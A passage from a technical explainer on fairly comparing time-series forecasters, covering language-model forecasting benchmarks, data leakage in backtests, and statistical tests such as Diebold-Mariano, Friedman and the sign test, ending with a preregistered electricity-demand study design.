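A language model can also forecast a series without being trained on it. LLMTime, a 2023 method, writes the past values as digits and asks the model to continue them. *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with small linear models trained on only the values in the language model's prompt, so the inputs are closely matched. The table shows results on the Monash archive, a public collection of series, with and without artificial disturbances.

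| Model | MAE, clean | MAE, added noise | MAE, missing values | MSE, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.912 | 0.953 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.846 | 0.960 |
| Linear (DLinear) | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.711 | 0.889 |

On clean data, GPT-4's absolute error is 1.7% lower than the linear model's, but its squared error is 7% higher. Noise hardly affects the linear model but makes both language models less accurate. Park and colleagues suspect that converting numbers into tokens magnifies small disturbances. Memorisation could also contribute, because the Monash data are public and a noisy series is harder to recognise.

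On three other datasets (transformer readings, exchange rates and weather), the linear model's absolute error was 12 to 36% lower than GPT-4o's. To save money, the researchers scored only the last test window of each dataset, so the exact margins are uncertain.

Newer results depend on how much the text helps with the task. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026) introduces a benchmark that combines series with text and other context, but the top six models are still foundation models that use only the numbers, with MASE from 0.734 to 0.791. The paper concludes that producing numerical forecasts directly remains difficult for language models. On the planned scenarios of *WhatIf-Bench*, however, the newest language models performed best. They beat foundation models that use covariates, both when the planned values had occurred before and when they were new. General knowledge of cause and effect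 should help there, and a series of numbers contains little of it.

### Who receives the text

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 forecasting tasks in which a good forecast requires a piece of text. In one, the text says that a cash machine will be inaccessible for several days, and the researchers set its withdrawals on those days to zero. Other texts say that a series measures solar power, give its long-run average, or describe a related series.

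Language models received the text, while statistical methods and time-series foundation models received only the numbers. The score is a version of CRPS:

$$\text{Score}=\alpha\left[\tfrac12\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\text{in}}+\tfrac12\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\text{out}}+10\,V\right]$$

The first average covers the period that the text is about, and the second covers all other steps. $V$ measures how far the forecast breaks limits stated in the text, and $\alpha$ puts all tasks on a common scale. If the cash machine is closed for 2 of 20 days, an error on one of those days counts nine times as much as the same error on another day. A forecaster that doesn't receive the text can lose points for breaking a limit that only the text states.

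| Forecaster | Receives the text | Score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.274 |
| Chronos | No | 0.326 |
| ARIMA | No | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | about 0.48 |
| ETS | No | 0.530 |

The figure for Llama without the text follows from the 67.1% improvement that Williams and colleagues report. Llama leads Chronos by 0.167 with the text and trails Chronos by about 0.16 without the text, so the text accounts for more than the whole lead. No version of Chronos accepts text, so the two-by-two split of information and method is incomplete. Some language models depended less on the text. With a different prompting method, several Llama 3 models beat at least five of the seven number-only methods on most tasks even without it.

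GPT-4o had the best average rank of all, but its average score was much worse than Llama's. A few forecasts missed by enormous margins, for example in a task whose text used scientific notation. The researchers capped the score of such failures at 5. A business would have to catch these errors before using the forecasts.

The tasks measure how well a model uses decisive text, but not how often a real company has such text. The researchers wrote the text to be relevant, so human reviewers judged it relevant in 95% of the cases they checked.

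Unequal access to text can be reasonable if the conclusion is about whole systems. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), on predicting the training runs of language models, gives language models descriptions of each run along with its curve, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 receive only the curve. The paper presents its five families of forecasters as ways a laboratory could get a forecast today, so the comparison is between whole systems.

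### Controls without text and with irrelevant text

*What If TSF* (Jang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids unequal access by scoring only systems that can read text. Each system forecasts the same series several times, and only the text about the future changes. The benchmark has 114 cases, with 38 each from the US natural gas price, an index of the dollar's value and opinion polls for political parties. In every case the system receives 24 past values and general background on the subject, and forecasts the next 20 values.

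The control is a forecast made without any scenario. A second forecast uses a scenario that describes what actually happened, such as a change in supply. A third uses a scenario unrelated to the series, which should leave the forecast almost unchanged.

| System | Fall in squared error with the true scenario | Cases that improved | Irrelevant scenario had almost no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
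| Mistral 7B | 7.2% | 55.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.3% | 60.8% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 65.5% | 85.1% |
| DoubleCast | 13.4% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| MoiraiAgent | 13.3% | 67.3% | 71.8% |

DoubleCast and MoiraiAgent, which combine a language model with a time-series model, benefit from the true scenario about as much as GPT-4o does, but irrelevant text noticeably changes their forecasts in about three cases out of ten. Testing only with the true scenario would not have revealed this. Even with the true scenario, every system's forecasts did not improve in about a third of cases or more.

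These gains are probably larger than a user would see, for two reasons. First, Jang and colleagues wrote the scenarios from sources that cover the forecast period, so the text contains facts that nobody had when the forecast began, as in a test of electricity forecasts that uses recorded weather. Second, they kept only cases in which Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 had all missed the outcome persistently and in the same direction. This is a sensible way to find periods in which something unusual happened, but it would make a comparison of those three models' errors with GPT-4o's on the selected cases unfair. Jang and colleagues don't make that comparison.

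### Turning a notice into a covariate

Like a promotion calendar, a notice can become a 0/1 column for a numerical baseline. Suppose an electricity company learns on Friday that "the plant closes on Monday". A regression for daily demand can include the closure as

$$\hat y_t=a_{d(t)}+\delta c_t$$

where $a_{d(t)}$ is the average demand on that day of the week with the plant open, and $c_t$ is 1 on days when the plant is closed and 0 on all others. Mondays with the plant open average 500 megawatts. The plant has closed on four earlier Mondays, when demand was 418, 424, 415 and 423 megawatts, an average of 420. The regression therefore estimates $\delta=-80$ and forecasts 420 for next Monday.

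Suppose a language model makes three forecasts of demand: one with the notice, one without it, and one with a notice about the plant's new canteen menu. Actual demand is then 425 megawatts.

| Forecaster | Text or column supplied | Forecast | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | None | 500 | 75 |
| Regression | Closure column | 420 | 5 |
| Language model | None | 495 | 70 |
| Language model | Closure notice | 430 | 5 |
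| Language model | Canteen notice | 470 | 45 |

The regression with the column does as well as the language model with the notice. If a study compared that language model only with the regression without the column, the language model would appear to cut the error from 75 to 5. The canteen notice lowered the language model's forecast by 25 megawatts, so part of its 65-megawatt response to the closure notice may come from any mention of the plant, whatever the notice says. One Monday could produce these numbers by chance, so a proper test would need many notices.

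The researcher must set the rules for the conversion in advance. "Closes on Monday" may mean for one day or permanently, and if it's permanent, the column stays at 1 from Monday onwards. A forecast made on Thursday can't use a notice that appeared on Friday. Whoever fills in the column must not know the later demand, or they may record only the closures that affected it.

A language model can convert the text into columns. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a separate model produces the numerical forecast, and a language model turns evidence from text into explicit revisions that a person can check. If researchers give the same columns to the regression and to a new method, they can compare the numerical forecasting without differences in how each method reads the text.

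Conversion works less well if the plant has never closed before. The column is then 0 throughout the history, so every value of $\delta$ fits the past equally well and the regression can't estimate the effect. If a meter shows that the plant normally uses 78 megawatts, the researcher can set $\delta$ to −78 and give the meter reading to all methods. Without a meter, a language model might still estimate the effect from what it has read about similar plants.

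| Content of the text | Fair input for a numerical baseline | What a language model may add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A scheduled event with earlier examples | A 0/1 column | Little |
| A limit, such as no solar power at night | A rule that cuts off impossible forecasts | Little |
| The average from before the recorded history | The same average as a starting level | Little |
| A new event of known size | A fixed adjustment | Little |
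| A new event of unknown size | A column without a usable coefficient | An estimate from similar events |
| A report with several vague hints | A crude score, such as good or bad news | A judgement of how the hints combine |

The researcher can't fully match the inputs in the last two rows, and the language model may have a real advantage there. To find the source of this advantage, the researcher can ask the language model for $\delta$ before the outcome is known and put that number into the regression. If the regression then forecasts as well as the language model, the advantage comes from knowledge about plants, not from how the language model extends the series.

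If a company already keeps a calendar of closures, the regression should include a closure column. Developers can reasonably argue for using a language model because converting thousands of notices by hand costs far more, but that expense doesn't apply to closures already in the calendar.

### Base rates and simple models for events

Language models that forecast events are usually compared with people and prediction markets, and classical baselines are easy to forget. The simplest is the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. If the number of protests in a country rose by at least 10% in 30 of the last 120 months, the base rate for such a rise is 25%. A forecaster who always answers 25% has an expected Brier score of $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$, provided the frequency stays the same, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

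A time-series model can do better than a base rate by using the latest value, since a rise is more likely after an unusually quiet month. The researcher fits ETS or ARIMA, simulates perhaps 1,000 possible futures and calculates the share in which protests rise by 10%. This share is a probability, so the researcher can compare it directly with the language model's answer. For questions without a suitable series, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty, the only baseline is a base rate from similar past cases, and people can disagree about which cases are similar.

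Base rates also affect how to interpret an average score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50% and half with a base rate of 5%.

| Forecaster | Brier score, 50% questions | Brier score, 5% questions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rates only | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on the rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
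| Better on the even questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Predicting rare events perfectly improves the average score less than a moderate gain on questions with roughly even odds. Reporting a skill score against the base rate separately for each group would show an improvement of 100% on the rare events and 40% on the even questions.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a running test that publishes 1,000 questions every two weeks whose answers are not yet known. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Others come from datasets on subjects such as conflicts, share prices and economic indicators, and typically concern whether a value will rise by a certain date.

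All forecasts were due on the same date. People received 200 of the questions ten days before it, and teams with language models received the full set 24 hours before. The table shows Brier scores from the first round, for horizons of up to 180 days. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two types of question.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
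| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the crowd's forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Giving Claude the crowd's forecast (the market price or the combined forecast on the website where the question appeared) improved its score on market questions by 20%. On dataset questions, where the extra input was a relevant current value, its score stayed the same. Adding news articles as well made its overall score slightly worse, at 0.127.

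The superforecasters and Claude had different information even when their forecasts were due on the same date. The superforecasters could look things up, and they recorded their searches and the pages they consulted. Their score also comes from the median of about eight people per question, who could read one another's reasoning halfway through, whereas each Claude score comes from a single prompt. The crowd's forecast given to Claude was ten days old by the due date.

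The main results include no statistical forecasts, although many of the dataset questions come from ordinary time series. Without statistical forecasts for comparison, it is hard to tell how good a score of 0.138 is. If every question had a base rate of 17%, always answering 17% would earn about the same score. The real questions have varying base rates, so a researcher would have to run simulations from ETS or ARIMA to judge the score.

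These scores are from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same 498 forecasts. Most of the answers were public by then, so the result depends on keeping later information away from the system.

### The crowd's forecast and access to search

A language model that can search the web may find the market price for the question it has to answer, in which case matching the market doesn't show forecasting skill. Scoring can make this problem worse. While a market question is open, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day, so a system that copies the crowd gets an error of almost zero.

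Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving the market price to every forecaster openly and measuring the improvement over it. Write $m$ for the market price, $p$ for the system's probability and $o$ for the outcome, 1 or 0. The edge on one question is

$$(m-o)^2-(p-o)^2$$

If the price is 0.7 and the system answers 0.8, the edge is 0.05 when the event happens and −0.15 when it doesn't. The expected edge is positive only if the true probability is above 0.75, that is, closer to the system's answer than to the price. A system that copies the price has an edge of zero. The price and the answer must come from the same moment, because a system with today's news will easily beat last week's price.

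Search causes other problems in a backtest, in which a system answers old questions as if the answers were still unknown. Search engines can exclude later pages, but the dates they use are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024 and limited the results to pages dated from January to September that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Later events can also affect how search engines rank correctly dated pages. A search for Wuhan, limited to pages from before the pandemic, showed the city's virology institute prominently.

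A filter that removes pages with later information will miss some of them. Searching a fixed archive of news articles with dependable dates is more reliable. The base-rate and time-series baselines need the same date limit, which is easier to enforce for a table of numbers.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers too. For example, a researcher in 2025 might reuse a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already been settled in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions that would be settled by the test date whatever the outcome. For questions from a prediction market, *AIA Forecaster* gives its system the closing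 date originally announced and withholds the date the question was actually settled.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different fault. They mostly ask about things that happened, because newspapers report those far more often than things that didn't. One such dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked in advance. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

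### Pretraining as an unmatched input

A language model can also have learned the outcomes from its pretraining data. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage and distinguish it from feature leakage, in which an input contains information from after the forecast date. A classical baseline fitted to one series up to that date does not have parametric leakage.

The problem affects time-series foundation models as well as language models. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Foundation Models*, found that 7% of datasets had not been used to train or fine-tune any of 15 models, close to the 6% from the larger count that Hyndman cites. Developers often use the same dataset for different purposes. Lag-Llama's developers used a dataset of Australian electricity demand for pretraining, while the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used it for testing, so a test on it cannot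 compare Lag-Llama fairly with Chronos. Such overlaps are hard to find when copies of a dataset have other names. For example, "Elecdemand" contains part of the same Australian data divided by 1,000.

Foundation models now lead many forecasting rankings. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) covers three of them in a snapshot of GIFT-Eval results, where each had a lower overall quantile error than every statistical or neural baseline listed.

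It is hard to say how far overlap inflates such scores. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment from *GIFT-Eval* with two versions of the foundation model Moirai. The pretraining data of one version contained 0.1% of the test data, while the other version had no overlap. The version with overlap had an average percentage error 7.6 to 59 percentage points lower. But the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so overlap may explain only part of the gap.

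### Shared shocks

As in the tourism example, a shared shock can help a model that has never seen the test series. How much it helps depends on how much of the variation is shared. Suppose electricity prices in two neighbouring countries deviate from their seasonal pattern by

$$g_t+u_{i,t}$$

where $g_t$ is an energy crisis that affects both countries and has a variance of 900, and $u_{i,t}$ is a local influence with a variance of 100. A forecaster who can predict neither has an expected squared error of 1,000. A model that learned $g_t$ from the first country's prices, and recognises the period in the second country's, can reach 100. It appears 90% better, but this advantage would vanish in the next crisis, because nobody could have trained on it.

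Meyer and colleagues describe this mechanism but do not measure it, and they expect its size to vary between subjects and events. A language model usually gets the date in its prompt, whereas a model that receives only numbers has to recognise the period from the shape of the series.

Few existing models were pretrained only on data from before the first test date, and retraining them with that cutoff is expensive. Rescaling or renaming the test series offers less protection, because many models rescale their inputs anyway. Artificial test series avoid overlap with the pretraining data, but success on them may not carry over to real data.

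### The fake date tests

Researchers who backtest with language models often just tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, checked whether models can follow this instruction.

One of their prompts gives the date as 15 May 2005, the US central bank's interest rate as 3.0%, economic growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. The model must forecast the interest rate a year later without using any knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same numbers and restriction but gives the date as 15 February 2030. A model that follows the restriction has the same usable information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution. If they differ, the model is probably using prior knowledge of 2005 and 2006.

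The researchers repeated this for interest rates, inflation and growth in 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts from each prompt. They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three open-weight models from 2025. All three models failed for all three variables, and the differences were clearest around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic in 2020.

Prior knowledge can help a model, as the figures for May 2021 show. Growth was 0.4%, inflation 4.2% and the interest rate zero. All three models forecast higher growth with the true date than with the fake one because they identified a recovery from the pandemic, even though their instructions forbade using any knowledge from after May 2018. A regression given only the same three numbers cannot distinguish a recovery from an ordinary slump.

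The models' explanations do not reliably show what information they used to make a forecast. In forecasts for November 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave sensible reasons for expecting a recession without mentioning later events. Yet when it was given the same figures dated 2030, it gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

A second test allows the model to use any information available up to the forecast date. Giving it the true date then lets it draw on legitimate background, such as news about the pandemic in 2021. A backtest can still be misleading, because the model will have no such background for the months after its training data end. Users can supply recent news, but it may be incomplete. The models failed this test too, but because they had also failed the first, the second result can't be used to tell which of the two problems was responsible.

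Neither test is conclusive. A model may fail because it reacts to the date itself, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month even when no later knowledge could be involved. Eliseev and Seleznev found that such effects were mostly much smaller than the differences between forecasts made with true and fake dates. A model may also pass because it uses later knowledge equally in both prompts. The tests detect differences between forecasts but don't measure how much a backtest overstates accuracy, so they can't be used to correct a score.

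### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

A forecast can't contain a leaked answer if nobody knows the answer yet. Paleka et al. and Meyer et al. both recommend tests on the real future, in which all forecasters submit by the same deadline and the organisers wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench does this for events, and Meyer et al. propose a permanent version for time series, with a deadline that keeps moving forward. Developers could then pretrain on whatever they like, and companies that keep their data secret could take part.

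Some researchers instead test a finished model on events after its stated knowledge cutoff, which avoids waiting for new events but is less safe. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o version with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The answer may have been a guess, since October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the company doesn't later add recent facts to the instructions that accompany every conversation.

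A forecast for the next year takes a year to score, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Short horizons give faster results, but those results are weak evidence about long horizons. Many questions may also depend on the same event, which rewards overconfidence. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either of two candidates is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A forecaster who treats one candidate's win as certain scores either 0 or 1, for a worse average of 0.5, but still beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods for this reason.

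The classical baseline should enter the same live test, refitted on all data up to the deadline. The language model should receive those latest values in its prompt, because its knowledge may be months old.

Even then, the language model and the regression don't start with the same knowledge. A language model that estimates the effect of the plant's first closure has been trained on text about other plants. This knowledge is legitimate because the model acquired it before the deadline, and a company choosing a forecaster has good reason to value it. But to claim that the language model forecasts better from the same information, a researcher should at least give the regression the closure column and the best available estimate of the closure's effect.

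## Deciding whether a difference is real, and a complete design

If a network and a regression have the same inputs and equally good settings, and the network's error is 2% lower, the difference could still be luck. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value depends on what would change if somebody repeated the comparison.

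| Test | What would change in a repetition | What would stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diebold-Mariano | The forecast dates | The series and the fitted models |
| Sign test | The datasets | The two methods |
| Friedman test | The datasets | The whole list of methods |
| Bootstrap over tasks | The selection of tasks | The methods and their errors on each task |

### Testing over forecast dates

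The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published their test in 1995. Write $d_t$ for the regression's loss minus the network's loss on forecast date $t$, where the loss can be squared error, absolute error or anything else the user cares about. Over $T$ dates with an average difference of $\bar d$, the statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)}}$$

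Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ dates apart, and $h$ is the number of steps ahead. If the methods are equally accurate and $T$ is large, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

The covariances matter because the same unexpected events affect the errors of forecasts for overlapping periods. Suppose a company issues a two-day-ahead forecast every day for 100 days. The average difference is 1, the variance is 25 and the covariance between neighbouring days is 7.5. Treating the days as independent gives a statistic of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.046. Including the covariance raises the variance in the formula from 25 to 40, which lowers the statistic to 1.58 and raises the p-value to 0.11.

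This is the right test for a company that has one power grid and two fitted models and wants to know which will do better next year, provided next year resembles the test period. It doesn't measure how much the results depend on the training seed or how the methods would compare on another grid.

### iPatch and the Friedman test

Claims about methods in general need evidence from many datasets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, set out the tests that machine-learning researchers now commonly use to test such claims. The sample size in these tests is the number of datasets, however many observations each contains.

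In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025 preprint), Brigato and colleagues built a model, iPatch, to show how a results table can mislead. iPatch combines iTransformer and PatchTST. It cuts the input into cycles, typically of one day, and applies attention first across the series and then across the cycles. The team compared iPatch with the five networks they had already tuned on 14 datasets.

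| Model | Sum of ranks | Average rank | Average MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPatch | 43 | 3.07 | 0.604 |
| TimeXer | 48 | 3.43 | 0.712 |
| PatchTST | 49 | 3.50 | 0.738 |
| TimeMixer | 50 | 3.57 | 2,408 |
| DLinear | 52 | 3.71 | 0.797 |
| iTransformer | 52 | 3.71 | 0.570 |

iPatch has the best average rank and the second-best average error, which many papers would present as a new state of the art. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks $R_j$ of $k$ models over $N$ datasets are more uneven than luck would make them:

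$$Q=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\bar R\right)^2$$

Here $\bar R=(k+1)/2$ is the average rank expected for each model if luck alone decided the ranks. With six models and 14 datasets, $\bar R$ is 3.5 and the factor in front is 4. The squared distances from 3.5, calculated from the rank sums to avoid rounding, add up to 0.286, so the statistic is 4 × 0.286 = 1.14, well below the 11.07 it would have to exceed to be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value is 0.95, so six equally good models would produce ranks at least this uneven 95% of the time. Demšar notes that this statistic is too conservative and gives a better version based on the F-distribution, which is 0.22 here, against a critical value of about 2.4.

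But a high p-value does not show that the six models are equally good. In the follow-up test that Demšar describes for comparing every pair, two average ranks must differ by at least

$$CD=q_{0.05}\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}=2.85\sqrt{\frac{42}{84}}=2.02$$

The best and worst ranks in the table are 0.64 apart. With 14 datasets, the test could easily miss a model that was slightly but consistently better than the others. A researcher who only wants to compare a new model with the existing ones can use a lower limit, 1.82, because this takes five comparisons instead of 15. The researcher has to choose this before seeing the ranks.

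### Eleven wins out of fourteen

Brigato and colleagues then compared the models in pairs with the sign test, which counts only wins. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, and they report this as significant with a p-value of 0.05.

The calculation is short enough to check by hand. If the models are equally good, each dataset is a coin toss, and 14 tosses have 16,384 possible outcomes. The number with at least 11 wins for iPatch is

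$$\binom{14}{11}+\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}=364+91+14+1=470$$

The one-sided p-value is therefore 470/16,384 = 0.029. The two-sided p-value also counts results equally lopsided in iTransformer's favour, so it is 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The discrepancy probably comes from Demšar, whose table for the two-sided test lists 11 wins out of 14 datasets as enough. That entry matches the normal approximation, which is too lenient for so few datasets. The exact two-sided test needs 12 wins.

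The one-sided value would be appropriate if the researchers had planned only this comparison and only an improvement could count. They did build iPatch as an upgrade of iTransformer, which supports using that value. However, they tested all 15 pairs of models. With 11 wins as the threshold, equally good models would produce 15 × 0.057 = 0.86 "significant" pairs on average, and the researchers found one. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) argues that researchers must control the risk of any false positive across all the pairs they test, whichever pairwise test they choose. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by 15, so iPatch would have needed 13 wins.

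The sign test also ignores the size of each win, and most of these wins are small. iPatch's MSE was less than 0.15% lower on ETTh2, on brain recordings called TDBrain and on Australian rainfall. Each of these differences is smaller than the gap between iTransformer's average and its best seed. If another set of seeds reversed one of those results, iPatch would have 10 wins and the two-sided p-value would be 0.18. Its losses include 5% on the electricity data and 26% on MotorImagery, another set of brain recordings.

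Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference. It ranks the 14 differences from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses separately. A result is significant when the smaller total is 21 or less. With percentage differences, the ranks of iPatch's losses on MotorImagery and electricity add up to at least 22, before counting its third loss. The evidence that iPatch improves on iTransformer is therefore weak. The Friedman result, which was the main point of the demonstration, is still valid.

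### Why seeds are not extra datasets

When every model is trained with five seeds, the five runs on one dataset share the same training data and test values, so a dataset that suits iPatch will usually suit it all five times. Counting the runs as 14 × 5 = 70 separate results therefore overstates the evidence. If iPatch beat iTransformer on the same 11 datasets with every seed, it would have 55 wins out of 70 and a p-value of about 0.000002, but the repeated runs would not show how the two models compare on a fifteenth dataset.

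Repeated runs on the same dataset should be averaged into one score. Averaging makes the score more accurate, and each dataset then contributes one difference to the test. Demšar knew of no test in which repeated results could count as separate observations when their training data overlap.

Forecast horizons can inflate the count in the same way. Four horizons on 14 datasets give 56 rows in a table, but the rows come from only 14 datasets. Those 14 are not all independent, because ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain readings from one electricity transformer, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 contain readings from another. iPatch beat iTransformer on all four. Counting each electricity transformer once leaves nine wins out of 12 and a two-sided p-value of 0.15.

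Some researchers instead count every series. *SETAR-Tree* (2022), which proposed a decision tree for forecasting, ranked the methods on each series of its eight main datasets, because averaging over a dataset first loses information. This is reasonable when the question is about more series from the same sources, such as other products from the same shop. It is much less convincing for a claim about new sources, because products in one shop share holidays and price rises, and a dataset with thousands of series would almost entirely determine the result.

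Another shortcut is to run a Diebold-Mariano test on each dataset and count only the significant wins. This discards the evidence in the other wins. In Demšar's extreme example, method A beats method B on all 1,000 independent datasets but never significantly, so the count is zero, even though A is very unlikely to have won every time by luck.

### Resampling the tasks

A p-value does not measure how much better one method is than another, so Shchur and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for fev-bench, using a bootstrap. They drew 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the benchmark, with replacement, so some tasks appeared several times and others not at all. They kept all models' errors on a task together and recalculated each model's lead over every other model. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of each pair's leads as the interval.

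Chronos-2's lead over every other model on the quantile score remained clearly above zero. The intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlapped heavily, so a slightly different set of tasks could have reversed their order. *EpiCastBench* (2026) used a rank-based test on epidemic data and found even less separation between models. TimesFM had the best average rank for long horizons and Chronos-2 for short and medium ones, but the differences among the foundation models were not significant.

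The bootstrap assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the kind of task users care about. fev-bench includes 26 datasets on energy, 20 on retail and 20 on cloud computing, so this assumption is only roughly true. Shchur and colleagues gave every subject area the same total weight to check whether the mixture mattered, and the ranking hardly changed.

### Choosing the datasets

None of these tests can correct for choosing datasets because a method did well on them. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much such a choice could improve a method's ranking. They ranked seven classical methods and six neural networks by sMAPE on 13 benchmark datasets, then searched for the subset of datasets that made each method look best.

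Researchers who choose which four datasets to report, a typical number in published studies, could present six of the 13 methods (46%) as the most accurate and ten (77%) as one of the top three. With three datasets, more than half of the methods could come first. Moving from three datasets to six reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but even with six, 77% of the methods could reach the top three. Informer could come first on a well-chosen set of five datasets, although it ranked anywhere from first to last across the whole collection. The neural network NHITS and the classical method ETS had the best median ranks, and ETS was the steadier of the two.

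These percentages show what somebody could achieve by trying every subset, not how often researchers do this. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for accidental selection. For example, a researcher who copies the datasets from an earlier paper on a similar network can unintentionally end up with a set that favors their own model.

Statistical tests also have little power when there are only a few datasets. A method that wins on four out of four datasets has a two-sided sign-test p-value of 0.125, and it needs to win on six out of six to get below 0.05.

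Leaving out a competing model can change which model ranks first, just as leaving out a dataset can. Brigato and colleagues point out that TimeXer would have ranked first in one of their comparisons if they had omitted iTransformer. The original TimeXer paper did not include TimeMixer, which was already available.

### A complete comparison for electricity demand

A researcher can prevent most of these problems by publishing the whole design, with a date, before seeing any test result. The design below compares four methods for forecasting hourly electricity demand.

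| Decision | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Main claim | With the same inputs, a network forecasts demand more accurately than a regression |
| Methods | Penalised regression, boosted trees (LightGBM), a network (TFT) and a foundation model (Chronos-2) |
| Datasets | Eight regional power grids |
| Task | Every Monday at midnight, forecast the next 168 hours |
| Training period | Four years, ending on 3 November 2024 |
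| Validation period | The following 52 weeks |
| Test period | 3 November 2025 to 1 November 2026 |
| Input set A | Past demand, the calendar and public holidays |
| Input set B | Set A plus archived weather forecasts |
| Tuning | 40 trials for each learned method, grid and input set |
| Final runs | Five new seeds with the chosen settings |
| Summary | Average MAE of the five runs on each grid |
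| Test | 95% interval for the average gain over the eight grids |
| Smallest gain that matters | 2% |

The main claim covers one pair of methods with input set B. The researcher reports all other comparisons as secondary and does not treat a low p-value among them as a discovery, because it could be low by chance. Chronos-2 is pretrained, so a win over the regression would support only a system claim.

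The researcher lists every public grid with enough hourly data and archived weather forecasts, then draws eight at random, with no more than one from any group of neighbours that share the same weather. Each forecast covers 168 hours (one week), a horizon Shchur and colleagues consider realistic for hourly energy demand. Forecasts are made weekly, so the 52 test windows don't overlap. The test period begins after Amazon published Chronos-2 in October 2025, so the model's original weights can't have been trained on the test data.

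Each method receives the same raw data in a form that suits it. The regression and the trees get a table with demand at the same hour in previous weeks, indicators for weekdays and holidays, and separate columns for cold and heat. TFT gets the sequence of past hours together with the calendar and weather forecast for the coming week. Chronos-2 gets the same sequences but is not trained on them. If someone finds another useful transformation during validation, all four methods may use it.

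The 40 trials cover the network's lookback window, size and learning rate; the number and depth of the trees; and the regression's penalty and temperature thresholds. All three learned methods minimise absolute error in training, and the researcher selects their settings by validation MAE. The researcher then trains each method on both earlier periods together and keeps its weights fixed for the whole test year, although each Monday's forecast uses the latest demand. The researcher restarts a run only if its error on the final weeks of training data is more than three times that of seasonal naive, and reports every restart.

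The smallest gain that matters should be based on the cost of errors. Suppose a grid operator's regression has a typical error of 100 megawatts, each megawatt of error costs €20,000 a year, and a neural network costs €40,000 a year more to run. The neural network must then reduce the typical error by at least two megawatts, or 2%, to pay for itself.

### Reading the result

For each grid, the researcher takes the logarithm of the ratio of the network's MAE to the regression's. Demšar warns against averaging over unrelated problems but accepts it for related ones, such as databases on the same disease from different hospitals, and the eight power grids are similarly related.

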